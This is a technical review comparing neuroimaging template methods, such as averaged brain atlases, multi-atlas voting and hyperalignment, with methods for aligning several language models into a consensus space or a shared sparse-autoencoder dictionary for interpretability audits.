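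An unusual starting brain makes wrong matches more likely. *Longitudinal Analysis of Image Time Series with Diffeomorphic Deformations*, which applies the method to 136 people, recommends starting from a brain near the middle of the group to keep the software from getting stuck on a poor solution. It also warns that resampling the image twice in each round can push the template off centre.

Guimond and colleagues remove linear differences before they average the shapes, so the template keeps the starting brain's overall size and proportions. A template that starts from a long brain, for example, stays long. A researcher who wants a template of average size has to average the linear differences separately.

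Joshi, Davis and colleagues (2004), in *Unbiased diffeomorphic atlas construction for computational anatomy*, avoid choosing a starting brain. They begin with a blurred average of all the linearly aligned scans, then look for the template I and the deformations h₁ to h_N that minimise

Σ [‖Iᵢ(hᵢ) − I‖² + D(hᵢ)²]

Here Iᵢ(hᵢ) is scan i after deformation, the first term measures how much its brightness still differs from the template's, and D measures how much deformation it needed. For any given set of deformations, the best template is the average of the deformed scans. The software therefore averages the scans, deforms each one slightly toward the average, and averages again. It builds large deformations from many small steps because adding two large deformations can fold tissue over itself.

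Joshi and colleagues made such a template from scans of eight two-year-olds and used it to label the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, in five other children. The average overlap with manual outlines, measured by the Dice coefficient, was 0.89 on the left and 0.87 on the right. In one child, the right caudate came out 18 per cent too small because the software had reached a poor solution. Its overlap was still 0.86, so the Dice coefficient alone would not have revealed the error. The study shows that the method works, but not how much it improves on a standard template, which it did not test on the same children.

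### How many people a stable average needs

A template that no longer depends on the starting brain still depends on the sample, because five other people would give a different average. To measure this effect, Fonov and Collins made a template from 2,000 scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and compared it with templates from random groups of 10 to 320 of the same people. They repeated the test 50 times for each group size and with two template-building programs.

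Templates made from fewer than 80 people differed visibly in anatomy from the one made from 2,000. About 160 people were enough for a stable average in most of the brain, though the template's position still varied by roughly 0.25 mm. This agrees fairly well with the figure of 200 from the earlier Chinese and American samples. The estimate of 160 may be slightly low because the smaller groups were drawn from the same 2,000 people, so a group of 320 supplied 16 per cent of the scans it was compared with.

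A stable template does not necessarily fit each person better, since the variation in individual registrations stayed about the same at every group size. Fonov and Collins note that neither program can unfold one person's cortex and refold it into another's pattern, and that some small folds may have no counterpart in other people.

A stable average can also be unrepresentative. About 98 per cent of the 2,000 people were white and 84 per cent were born in England, so adding more people from the same source would make the template more precise but no more suitable for other populations. Fonov and Collins expect that a more diverse or diseased group would need a different number of people.

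### Templates built for one study

A template made from a study's own participants matches them in age, ancestry and scanner, and may help most when their brains are unusual. *The optimal template effect in hippocampus studies of diseased populations* (2010) compares four such templates for people with epilepsy, ranging from the scan of the most typical participant to an average of both shape and appearance. The average of both gave the most accurate outlines of the hippocampus. Its advantage was greatest on the diseased side of the brain and insignificant on the healthy side.

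*The Impact of Atlas Formation Methods on Atlas-Guided Brain Segmentation* (Zöllei, Shenton and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the way a template is made changes a study's findings. The scans came from 16 people with schizophrenia, 17 with affective psychosis and 17 healthy people. In an earlier study with manual outlines, three of six brain structures had differed in size between the groups. The researchers repeated the comparison with automatic outlines based on ten atlases.

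Four of the atlases used a fixed template from a single scan, and none of them reproduced all the manual findings. The other six used a template that the software computed from the group during registration, and three of those reproduced all the findings. These counts depend on the significance threshold, since one of the atlases that failed narrowly missed a difference (p = 0.054).

Zöllei and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second test. They had made a separate atlas for each of the three groups, and with the fixed template these atlases had produced significant differences in five structures instead of three. They therefore used all three atlases to outline the brains of the same healthy people. Each structure should have measured the same with every atlas, but the sizes differed significantly in five of the six structures. So some of the apparent differences between patients and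 healthy people could have come from the atlases. The team found no significant bias of this kind with the computed templates.

All four atlases that used only healthy participants as the common reference missed the difference in the left superior temporal gyrus, at the side of the brain. This may be because healthy brains did not represent the patients, or because 17 people were too few.

Study-specific templates are less stable when a study has few participants. A template built from 20 people may match their age and ancestry more closely than a standard template does, but another 20 people from the same population would give a visibly different one.

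### One template for each person

A template made from a person's own scans matches that person most closely. Reuter and colleagues use one to measure change over time without treating any single scan as the baseline. Their software aligns all of a person's scans to the median of those scans, recomputes the median, and repeats until the alignment stops changing. It uses the final median image as a common starting point for labelling each scan, but lets the labels change freely from there.

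The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. One person with Huntington's disease was scanned 18 times over seven years. Movement blurred some of the scans, and parts of the brain had shrunk. The median image still had sharp edges, while the mean image was softer.

Reuter and colleagues tested the method on the same pairs of scans, taken minutes apart, that they had used to look for false changes. When the software labelled each scan independently, the two outlines of the left hippocampus had an average overlap of 0.875. Starting from the personal template raised this to 0.948. Part of the gain may come from how the team measured overlap, because they had to resample the independent labels first.

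More consistent measurements allow a smaller study. If everything else stays the same, the share of participants needed is

σ_L²(1 − ρ_L) / [σ_C²(1 − ρ_C)]

where L is the method with the personal template and C is independent processing. The variance σ² is the unexplained variation in the measurements, and ρ is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same person. If the variance stays the same and the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.96, the study needs only 40 per cent as many people. In scans taken two weeks apart, Reuter and colleagues found that the personal template would usually cut the number needed by more than half.

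The method also helped to distinguish groups of patients. People who carried the Huntington's gene but were more than 11 years from the expected start of symptoms were already losing volume in the caudate and putamen faster than healthy people. Independent processing was too variable to distinguish the groups well. The method assumes that a person's head size stays roughly constant, so it needs changes before it can be used for young children.

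### Returning to standard coordinates

If every study has its own template, locations can't be compared directly across studies. Researchers usually solve this by registering each scan to the study or personal template, registering that template to a standard one, and combining the two transformations. They should apply the combined transformation to each scan in one step, because every extra resampling blurs the image.

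The second mapping adds its own error, but everyone in a study shares it. Suppose it places a groove 2 mm too far forward in standard coordinates. The groove will be 2 mm off for both patients and healthy participants, so the comparison between them is unaffected. If another study's mapping places the groove 1 mm too far back, the two studies will report locations 3 mm apart for the same groove. Study templates therefore protect comparisons within a study better than comparisons between studies.

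With personal templates, the second mapping differs from person to person, so its errors can affect group comparisons. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring change before the second mapping. *Longitudinal deformation based morphometry pipeline to study neuroanatomical differences in structural MRI* describes a method that first calculates how much each part of a person's brain has grown or shrunk, using that person's own template, and then moves the results into a common space. An error in the second step can misplace a change but does not create one. In tests with artificial volume changes and real repeated scans, the method was more sensitive than the alternative and less likely to give false positives.

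Aligning one template to another can also change a study's findings. *Comparison of different group-level templates in gradient-based multimodal connectivity analysis* examines templates of how brain regions connect, rather than of their shape, in people with autism. Using a template from a separate set of people, who were older and included more women, the researchers found expected differences in some networks that they missed with the study's own templates. When they aligned a study template to that outside template, the result combined properties of both, but differences in some other regions became weaker. They suggest age explains this, because earlier studies had found stronger effects there in adults than in children. Because the true size of the differences is unknown, it is hard to tell whether the weaker result is more accurate.

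### Votes from several atlases

Researchers who need labels more than a common space can use several atlases instead of one. Experts make each atlas by outlining the structures in one brain by hand. Software then transfers the labels from every atlas to a new scan and assigns each voxel the label it receives most often.

Voting helps because atlases make different mistakes. If five atlases each label a voxel correctly 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. Real errors are not fully independent. Five atlases made from young adults may all misplace the same border in an older brain, and voting cannot correct an error they all share.

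Heckemann and colleagues (2006) tested the method on 30 healthy brains with 67 hand-labelled structures, using the other 29 to label each brain. *Multi-atlas segmentation of subcortical brain structures via the AutoSeg software pipeline* reports a later method that uses 15 atlases and gives more weight to those that resemble the new scan. The table shows the average overlap with manual outlines.

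| Structures | One atlas | Several atlases | Same scans in both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 structures | 0.754 | 0.836 | Yes |
| Caudate and putamen | 0.747 | 0.815 | No |
| Six deep structures | 0.79 | 0.812 | No |

The first row is the best evidence because only the number of atlases changed. The other two rows compare the newer software with results from earlier studies, so differences between the scans could explain some of the improvement.

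The choice of atlases still matters. In *Atlas pre-selection strategies to enhance the efficiency and accuracy*, accuracy rose steeply as the number of atlases increased from five to 15, then more slowly. But the five atlases that best matched a scan, by either of two good measures of similarity, did about as well as 25 chosen at random. Using many atlases can therefore make up for a poor match, but it takes far more computation than finding a few good ones.

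The same approach works for measuring shape. Koikkalainen and colleagues (2011) registered scans of 772 people to several templates and combined the measurements of local volume. The combined measurements distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 86 per cent accuracy, significantly better than measurements from a single template. They distinguished people whose mild cognitive impairment later got worse from those who remained stable with 72 per cent accuracy.

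### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

A single atlas gives every voxel a label and no indication of how far to trust it. With several atlases, the split in the votes provides one. A standard measure is the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of atlases that vote for label k. If all ten atlases agree, H is 0. If the vote is nine to one, H is 0.47, and if it is six to four, H is 0.97. A researcher could map these values across the brain and check the voxels with the highest scores by hand.

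Joshi and colleagues combined caudate outlines from the eight children in their study into an atlas. Each voxel records the share of children whose caudate covers that point, and the average outline runs where that share is 50 per cent. They also tried an algorithm called STAPLE, which estimates how accurate each outline is and gives the more accurate ones more weight. The two methods produced almost the same overlap with manual outlines.

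Disagreement can mean that the registration failed or that the border itself is unclear. The caudate touches the nucleus accumbens, with no visible boundary between them on these scans. In the data from Zöllei and colleagues, two experts' outlines of the left superior temporal gyrus overlapped with a third expert's by an average of 77 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the left amygdala. The automatic outlines also had their lowest overlap on the gyrus, at 70 per cent.

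Agreement between atlases is weaker evidence than disagreement, because atlases with a shared bias can all be wrong. An auditor who read a model through several dictionaries would have the same problem. If a feature had different descriptions in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen dictionaries, the auditor would know to look closer. But matching descriptions could still contain the same mistake, especially if one language model had written all the labels.

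### Matching brains by their responses

All these methods match brains by anatomy, but two people can have the same folds and still process information in slightly different places. Hyperalignment instead matches people by how their brains respond, which makes it the closest equivalent to what Puri and colleagues do with language models.

Everyone in the study watches the same film in the scanner. Each person's responses form a matrix with one row for each moment and one column for each voxel. The software takes the first person's matrix as a reference and uses orthogonal Procrustes to rotate the second person's to fit it. It averages the two, rotates the third person's matrix to fit the average, and continues through the group. It then fits every matrix to the group average.

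Haxby and colleagues (2011) tested this in the ventral temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise faces and objects. They fitted the rotations on one half of an action film and tested them on the other. A classifier had to identify which 18-second segment a person was watching, using only other people's responses as examples. It was right about 71 per cent of the time after hyperalignment, compared with 32 per cent after anatomical alignment. In separate experiments with pictures, the classifier did about as well with other people's hyperaligned data as with the person's own.

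This is a large gain, and much of it comes from detail that anatomical templates cannot capture. The rotations also depend on the shared material. Those that Haxby and colleagues fitted on responses to a few categories of pictures worked less well for the film, because the pictures evoked a narrower range of responses.

The choice of starting person should matter little. If everyone's responses were rotated copies of one pattern, starting with someone else would rotate the common space and its axes but leave every distance within it unchanged. Haxby and colleagues then replaced the axes with the directions along which the group's responses varied most, and 35 of these were enough for their tests. Real responses also contain noise and individual differences, so the starting person could still have a small effect.

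Hyperalignment gives a better fit but makes some comparisons harder. A researcher can place an ordinary scan on MNI152 years after it was taken, but can add a new person to a hyperaligned group only if that person has responded to the same material as the group. The axes of the common space also have no anatomical names, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

### Even sampling of the cortex

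The placement of a template's measurement points can also introduce bias. Surface templates represent the cortex as a mesh of points. To make the mesh, software inflates the folded cortex into a sphere and spaces the points evenly on it. The inflation stretches some areas more than others, so the points are unevenly spaced on the real cortex. In an analysis that weights all points equally, an area with twice as many points per square centimetre counts twice as much for its size.

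Feilong and colleagues (2024) built a surface template called onavg, whose points are evenly spaced on the cortex itself. They used scans of 1,031 people, about 25 times as many as earlier surface templates used. Classifiers were consistently more accurate with onavg than with other surface templates, and reached the same performance with about three-quarters as much data.

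## Consensus spaces averaged over several models

A consensus space is a coordinate system computed from several models, so no single model has to serve as the reference. Researchers build one much like an averaged brain template, except that they match the models by their responses to shared inputs, as hyperalignment does with people. A consensus space avoids some of the problems of a single reference, but it still depends on which models are averaged.

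### Rotating every model towards the average

The standard method is Generalized Procrustes Analysis (GPA), which John Gower published in 1975. Each of M models processes the same texts, which gives matrices X₁ to X_M with one row per text. GPA looks for a rotation or reflection Qₘ for each model and a consensus G that minimise

Σ ‖XₘQₘ − G‖²   subject to QₘᵀQₘ = I

Finding everything at once is hard, but each half of the problem is easy. If the rotations stay fixed, the best G is the mean of the rotated matrices. If G stays fixed, ordinary orthogonal Procrustes gives the best rotation for each model. The software therefore alternates between the two:

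1. Start with a provisional G, such as the first model's matrix.
2. Rotate every model to fit G as closely as possible.
3. Replace G with the mean of the rotated matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Neither step can increase the error, so the process settles on a solution, although not always the best possible one. The first model has no lasting special status, because from then on the software rotates it towards the mean like all the others.

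When G is the mean, the error also equals

(1/M) Σ ‖XₘQₘ − XₙQₙ‖²

where the sum covers every pair of models m and n. GPA therefore makes the models agree with one another as closely as rotations allow, and every pair counts equally.

To give all the models the same number of activations, researchers either pad the narrower ones with columns of zeros or use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps only the directions along which a model's activations vary most, so it can discard a rare concept before the averaging begins.

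### Translations that agree by any route

To translate from model n to model m, a researcher rotates into the consensus and back out again, using QₙQₘᵀ. A detour through model k gives the same result, because QₖᵀQₖ = I:

(QₙQₖᵀ)(QₖQₘᵀ) = QₙQₘᵀ

If maps are fitted separately for each pair of models, mapping A to C directly and mapping it through B can give different results. Suppose the best rotation is 30 degrees from A to B, 40 from B to C, and 64 from A to C. Going through B then gives 70 degrees instead of 64. In a consensus space, the three rotations might become 28, 38 and 66 degrees, so both routes give 66.

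Passing every translation through a single reference model would also make the translations consistent, but any peculiarity of that model would then affect all of them. Both approaches need fewer rotations than aligning each pair of models separately. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but need only 20 rotations into a consensus.

### Linking two models through others

A consensus can improve a poor match between two models. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, created a poorly matched pair by replacing 85 per cent of the training photographs for two image models with edge drawings. They then trained a simple classifier on one model's activations and tested it on the other's, using ordinary photographs. Accuracy was low with a direct map between the two models, but it rose steadily as the team added standard image models to the consensus.

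An auditor whose subject model matches a reference poorly might benefit in the same way. But the added models helped with everyday photographs, which they all represent well, and they could not have supplied a concept that none of them had.

Adding a model to a consensus also takes little compute, because the software can keep G fixed and fit only the new model's rotation. Achara and colleagues started with ten image models and added ten more, one at a time. Accuracy was on average only 0.002 lower than after refitting everything, and in a timing test, adding a model took about 5 per cent as long as a refit.

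If G stays fixed, however, only the first ten models define the space. That hardly mattered here, but the later models were also image models, and several were larger versions of designs already in the first ten. The loss could be greater for a model unlike all the earlier ones.

### Preserving geometry or increasing agreement

Achara and colleagues compared GPA, which keeps each model's distances and angles, with two methods that distort them to make the models agree more. Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) uses linear maps that can stretch and mix directions. The team's own method, Geometry-Corrected Procrustes Alignment (GCPA), starts from GPA, then trains a small network to move each item towards the models' average direction for it, with a penalty for moving it too far.

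They tested these methods on TED talk transcripts in ten languages, using a different model for each language. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose nearest neighbour in another language was the correct translation.

| Method | Average over language pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 43.0 | 23.0 |
| GPA | 43.3 | 23.6 |
| GCCA | 48.7 | 28.8 |
| GCPA | 50.3 | 31.4 |

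GPA barely improved on separate rotations, so its main benefit in this test was consistency. GCPA scored highest, but its correction also simplified the space, with 321 directions accounting for 95 per cent of the variation, compared with 518 under GPA. The correction helps to find translations, but an auditor often wants to know how a model differs from others, and pulling every model towards the average could erase that difference.

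The correction can also lower accuracy when the average is poor. In a consensus of only two models, with edge drawings replacing half the photographs, accuracy was 0.72 with GPA and 0.64 with GCPA. GPA is therefore probably the safer choice for an audit, despite its lower retrieval scores.

### Five language models in one space

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, applied GPA to four transformers from different developers (Qwen2.5 1.5B, Pythia 1.4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo 1B) and to Mamba 1.4B, which has a different design. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts, each with 20 texts in each of ten categories, such as facts, questions and code. They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of a text and used PCA to reduce the averages to 100 dimensions.

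To test the space, the team took a new text's position according to one model and found the nearest of 32 new texts according to another. The score is the share of cases in which the nearest text was the same text, and guessing would score 0.03. The team did not test code or texts in languages other than English.

| Layer | Consensus space | Separate linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
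| Middle (25 to 75 per cent of the way through) | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.56 to 0.67 |

The advantage at the final layer may have little to do with averaging. A separate linear map had up to 4.2 million parameters, and the team fitted it on 128 texts, so it could easily overfit them. A rotation in 100 dimensions has only 4,950 parameters. The team would have needed to compare the consensus with separate rotations in the same 100 dimensions to isolate its effect. Achara and colleagues did compare rotations with rotations, and they found a gain of 0.3 percentage points.

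The poor result in the middle layers is a more serious problem for auditors, because interpretability researchers often study those layers. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, trained their crosscoders on middle layers. Gabriel and colleagues found that two directions accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers, but only 10 to 20 per cent in those of Mamba. A rotation cannot change how variance is spread over directions, which may partly explain why the more flexible linear maps did better.

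How unusual Mamba looks depends on the measure. Without fitting any map, the team measured how often a given text had the same closest neighbour in two models. On the first set of texts, the neighbours matched 39 per cent of the time for pairs of transformers and 23 per cent for pairs that included Mamba. On the second set, the figures were 47 and 31 per cent. The four pairs with Mamba had the lowest match rates of the ten on both sets.

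In the consensus space, the two weakest translations were between Mamba and Qwen, both below 0.80 on the first set. With separate linear maps, however, the best score was 0.97, between Mamba and SmolLM2. Mamba probably contains much of the same information as the other models but stretches it differently, which only the linear maps can correct. Averaging over tokens may also have put Mamba at a disadvantage, because its last-token activations separated the categories better.

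### Gaps in the shared texts

Some apparent disagreement between models came from the choice of texts. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted the space without code or multilingual texts, the score on those two categories was 0.45. Including those texts raised it to 0.84, while the score on the other eight categories fell only from 0.92 to 0.90.

Some new kinds of text caused more trouble than others. Commands and lists scored 0.90 although the team had fitted the space without any, but mathematical expressions scored 0.30, where guessing would score 0.10. Ordinary prose full of numbers scored 0.81, so symbols rather than numbers seem to cause the difficulty. These figures are rough because there were only about ten texts of each type. Still, an auditor planning to examine a model's answers about Chinese politics should include texts on that subject in the fit, since this seems to do little harm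 elsewhere.

A high retrieval score does not guarantee that the space predicts how a model will behave. A question's position seemed to predict whether Pythia would answer it correctly, but it only had to distinguish arithmetic from factual questions, because Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right. Among the factual questions alone, the team found no clear evidence that position predicted correctness.

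The study is also small. It used models with one to two billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. The team wrote all 400 texts itself and ran everything on one laptop. The results show that GPA can connect models with different designs, but not that it would work as well on the much larger models that auditors have to assess.

### Inputs on which models disagree

Once several models share a space, researchers can measure disagreement on a single input. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, use the distance between a model's position for an input and the consensus position:

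rₘ = ‖xₘQₘ − g‖

Here xₘ is model m's row for that input, and g is the consensus row. They calculated these residuals for four vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images. On the images where the vision models agreed most, the similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high as on other images.

The team also built a consensus from three of the models at a time and measured how far the fourth was from it. The fourth model tended to be farther from the consensus on images where the other three disagreed more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. Some images therefore seem to divide models in general. But even the highest correlation accounts for only 18 per cent of the variance, so most of the variation in a model's residuals is either particular to that model or noise.

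An auditor should therefore look at each model's residual separately. If four models have residuals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.3, the same as if all four were at 0.3.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) scores each input by how similar its positions are across models. Language models agreed most on sentences about everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair. They agreed least on technical and biomedical statements, sentence fragments and text written for search engines. Agreement was higher for more predictable sentences, but the correlation was only 0.19 after adjustment for other properties, so predictability explains little of the difference.

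These scores also depend on which shared inputs are used to fit the rotations. When Saha and colleagues left a category of images out of the fit, the scores for that category were largely unrelated to those from a fit that included it. A large residual on a subject may therefore mean only that the fit left out that subject.

Residuals can also be too small. Hosseini and colleagues fitted their rotations on the same 1,024 images they scored, in a space of 1,536 dimensions, so the rotations could partly line up noise. Saha and colleagues avoided this by scoring new inputs. Noise can also bias the consensus. *Template shape estimation* (2016) shows that when measurements contain errors, GPA's estimate of the average form stays biased even as the sample grows.

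### The majority's template

Suppose ten models contribute to a consensus and only one has a direction for signs that a text is a test. On a text with such signs, that model has a value of 1 along the direction and the other nine have 0. The consensus value is the average, 0.1, so the residual has a magnitude of 0.9 for the unusual model and 0.1 for each of the others. The unusual model's rotated activations still contain the information, but someone who labels only the consensus directions will probably miss it.

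The rotations also favour the majority. If nine of ten models are versions of Llama, 36 of the 45 pairs contain only Llama models, so the consensus is close to a Llama template even though no single model defines it. Developers often release many versions of a popular model, so a collection of available models would probably be unbalanced in this way. The MNI152 brain template, an average of mostly Caucasian young adults, has the same weakness.

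Some evidence fits this argument. In a consensus of three image models from the Swin family, Saha and colleagues could use Swin-B's position for an image to find the same image in another model 97 per cent of the time. In a mixed consensus of 21 models, they could do so 69 per cent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the template's effect, because the models they searched in the mixed consensus were also less like Swin-B.

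Among their language models, the number of models from a family did not alone determine how well those models fit the consensus space. Five of the twelve were from the Qwen2.5 family, yet three of those five had the lowest retrieval scores, between 55 and 70 per cent. Gemma 2 2B, the only Gemma model, scored 97 per cent, although the Gemma family matched the others worst in Kim and Han's study.

In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 vision and language models. They used GPA to separate the directions in which the models vary together from the "private" directions in which they do not. They interpret the private part as abilities specific to each model. An auditor who kept only the shared part would lose those abilities, along with any noise in the private part.

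### Weights and residuals

Researchers could reduce the majority's influence by weighting the models unequally, but some common weights increase it. The table uses the earlier example of nine models with a value of 0 and one with a value of 1.

| Weighting | Consensus value | Residual of the unusual model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement weights | 0.007 | 0.993 |
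| Equal weight for each group of similar models | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances instead of squared distances. In *A landmark-based algorithm for automatic pattern recognition and abnormality detection*, Huzurbazar, Kuang and Lee (2016) calculate it by weighting each shape in inverse proportion to its distance from the average. This reduces the influence of corrupted data on the average, but it also reduces the influence of an unusual brain or model.

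Agreement weights go further by reducing the influence of models that disagree with the others. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to combine image models before matching them with text models. A model that agrees with the others half as much as is typical contributes a sixteenth as much as a typical model, the figure used in the table. With 11 image models and 13 text models, some runs with equal weights failed, and agreement weights prevented this. These weights can therefore be useful, but they move the consensus further from the models that already fit it worst.

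Excluding unusual models has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues left out five candidates that failed their screening test, and Achara and colleagues recommend considering a model's agreement with the existing consensus before adding it. Yet in Achara and colleagues' test, the model that agreed most with the consensus improved the original models' accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while two that agreed less improved it by 1.3 and 1.5 points. Versions of three models fitted on edge drawings did reduce accuracy, by up to 0.9 points. A single agreement score therefore does not distinguish useful disagreement from harmful disagreement.

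The method in the last row of the table makes similar models share a weight. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop such weights for news feeds, so that someone who posts a thousand near-copies of a message gains little extra visibility. Their method needs only a distance between items, so it could be applied to models using the Procrustes distance. Adding a tenth version of Llama would then barely change the consensus. However, they did not test the method on models, and it would give one faulty model as much weight as a whole family. A consensus halfway between two groups of models might also describe neither group well.

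Reporting residuals is simpler and works with any weighting. Alongside each description, an auditor could give the subject model's residual on new texts about the same topic, and the range of residuals among the models used to build the consensus. If the subject model is far outside that range, the auditor should examine it directly instead of relying on the consensus.

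## Feature dictionaries trained on several models or on one

A consensus space gives several models common coordinates, but its directions are unlabeled. Researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models, label each feature once, and use the label for every model. Crosscoders work this way, but Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to find differences between two models. The dictionaries in this section are meant to contain features with the same meaning in every model. The alternative is to train and label a separate dictionary for each model.

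### Two designs from image models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced USAE, a method for training a shared feature dictionary, and tested it on three image models. At each training step, the software picks one model at random, and that model's encoder determines which features are active and how strongly. Every model's decoder then tries to rebuild that model's own activations from these feature strengths. Most of the analysis concerns features that all three models share, but the team also found some that were particular to one model, DinoV2.

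USAE does not force two models to activate the same features for the same image. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) make every model use the same features by adding up the models' feature strengths and keeping only the features with the highest totals. They trained this dictionary on an image model and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. On their measure of how well concepts matched across the three, SPARC scored 0.80 and USAE scored 0.22.

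Some of that gain follows from the rule. Every SPARC feature was active either in all three models or in none, whereas more than half of USAE's features were missing from at least one. An auditor who found no exclusive features in a SPARC dictionary would learn very little about the models, because the rule produces that result.

### How SharedSAE works

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models, using four small base models from different developers: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features, 128 of them active at a time, and describes one layer in each model, about 85 per cent of the way through.

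The team first matched the text across four tokenizers, extending a procedure that Jiralerspong and Bricken had used for two. The procedure finds the shortest matching stretches of text and pairs the activations at the end of each. In 93 per cent of cases, a match needed only one token from each model.

Matching failed in nine of about 11,500 stretches of English web text. Seven of the failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao words, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character. A dataset with more text in these scripts would probably lose more of that text, so the dictionary would learn less about it.

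Next, each model's own encoder turns its activations xₘ into a list of feature strengths:

aₘ = ReLU(Eₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + cₘ)

These strengths act as votes. The software divides each list by its length, adds the lists together, and selects the 128 features with the highest totals:

v = a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

The division prevents a model with large activations from dominating the choice of features. Suppose two features have strengths of 80 and 60 in one model, and 0 and 1 in another. The raw totals are 80 and 61, so the first feature is selected. Dividing the first model's strengths by 100 and the second's by 1 gives totals of 0.8 and 1.6, so the second feature is selected instead. The division affects only this choice, and the selected features keep their original strengths in each model.

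Each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activations from the model's own feature strengths and, separately, from each other model's strengths after a correction for scale. Rebuilding from other models' strengths encourages a feature to stand for the same thing in every model. In an early version of the dictionary, for example, feature 8319 responded most strongly to the word "free", at the same 15 places in the text in all four models.

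In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone, so an auditor can use the finished dictionary on a single model without running the other three.

### Results on four models

The table gives the fraction of variance explained on new text. A dedicated SAE is one trained for that model alone.

| Dictionary | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
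| Dedicated SAE | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, one model voting | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| USAE, one model encoding | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 |
| SPARC, all models voting | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.763 | 0.631 | 0.732 |
| SPARC, one model voting | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |

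On average, SharedSAE explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as dedicated SAEs do, but the loss is larger for Gemma than for Llama. The unexplained share rises from 19.3 to 20.6 per cent for Llama, an increase of about a fifteenth, and from 13.2 to 17.9 per cent for Gemma, an increase of more than a third.

The reconstructions also preserve most of the information the models use for prediction. Ognev and colleagues first replaced each model's activations with their average, which made its predictions much worse. They then used a dictionary's reconstruction of the activations instead. SharedSAE's reconstruction recovered 95.7 per cent of the lost performance, compared with 96.3 per cent for dedicated SAEs.

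In the jointly trained dictionary, the strengths of the same feature in two models had a median correlation of 0.79 when each model selected features on its own. This is high agreement, since the best matches between separately trained SAEs reached only about 0.43, and even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds reached only 0.77. However, training directly rewards this agreement through the task of rebuilding other models' activations. In an earlier version with less data, the correlation was 0.87 with that task and 0.70 without it. Most of the agreement therefore remains without the reward, but a correlation from a jointly trained dictionary overstates how similar the models are.

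### Why Gemma 3 did so badly

Two of the designs nearly failed on Gemma but worked tolerably on the other three models. Ognev and colleagues attribute this to scale and a lack of training in choosing features independently.

The typical size of an activation list varies about a thousandfold across the four models. An early version of SharedSAE added the models' raw votes, which gave Gemma 93 per cent of the total. That version retained 96 per cent of the performance of Gemma's own SAE, but only 90 to 92 per cent for the other three models. Rescaling every model's activations beforehand overcorrected and left Gemma with 7 per cent of the vote. Of the three methods, only normalising the votes gave each model a quarter.

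A bigger problem for SPARC than scale is that its training never lets a model select features alone. SPARC rescales every activation vector to the same length and gave Gemma about 21 per cent of the vote, so scale cannot be the whole explanation. Training the early SharedSAE without single-model selection had a similar effect. Gemma alone scored 0.155, compared with 0.727 when single models selected features half of the time. In USAE, where one model always does the encoding, Gemma scored 0.787.

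SPARC also used fewer features for Gemma. When each model selected features alone, Gemma used 7,719, while the others used between 23,000 and 31,000. It is still unclear why Gemma did so much worse than the others. It has the most extreme scale of the four models but is also the narrowest, with 1,152 activations per layer instead of 2,048, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences. Lack of training on single models cannot explain the crosscoder's score either, because a crosscoder always reads all the models together. Unbalanced scale may explain that score.

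Gemma's low scores therefore reflect the dictionaries more than Gemma itself, because the same activations gave 0.233 with one design and 0.821 with another. An auditor who had tried only the crosscoder might have concluded that Gemma's concepts were unlike those of the other models.

### Adding a model that was left out

The closest test of a fixed reference is to train a dictionary without one model and attach that model afterwards. Ognev and colleagues did this for each of their four models. Each time, they froze the dictionary trained on the other three and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the model they had left out. When the attached models voted alone, they reached 97 to 98 per cent of the variance explained by their own SAEs.

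Those comparison SAEs had a shorter training run than the ones in the table above. Compared with the fully trained SAEs, the attached models would reach about 94 to 96 per cent. The loss is still small, and when each model was compared with its own short-run SAE, Gemma's loss was no larger than the others'.

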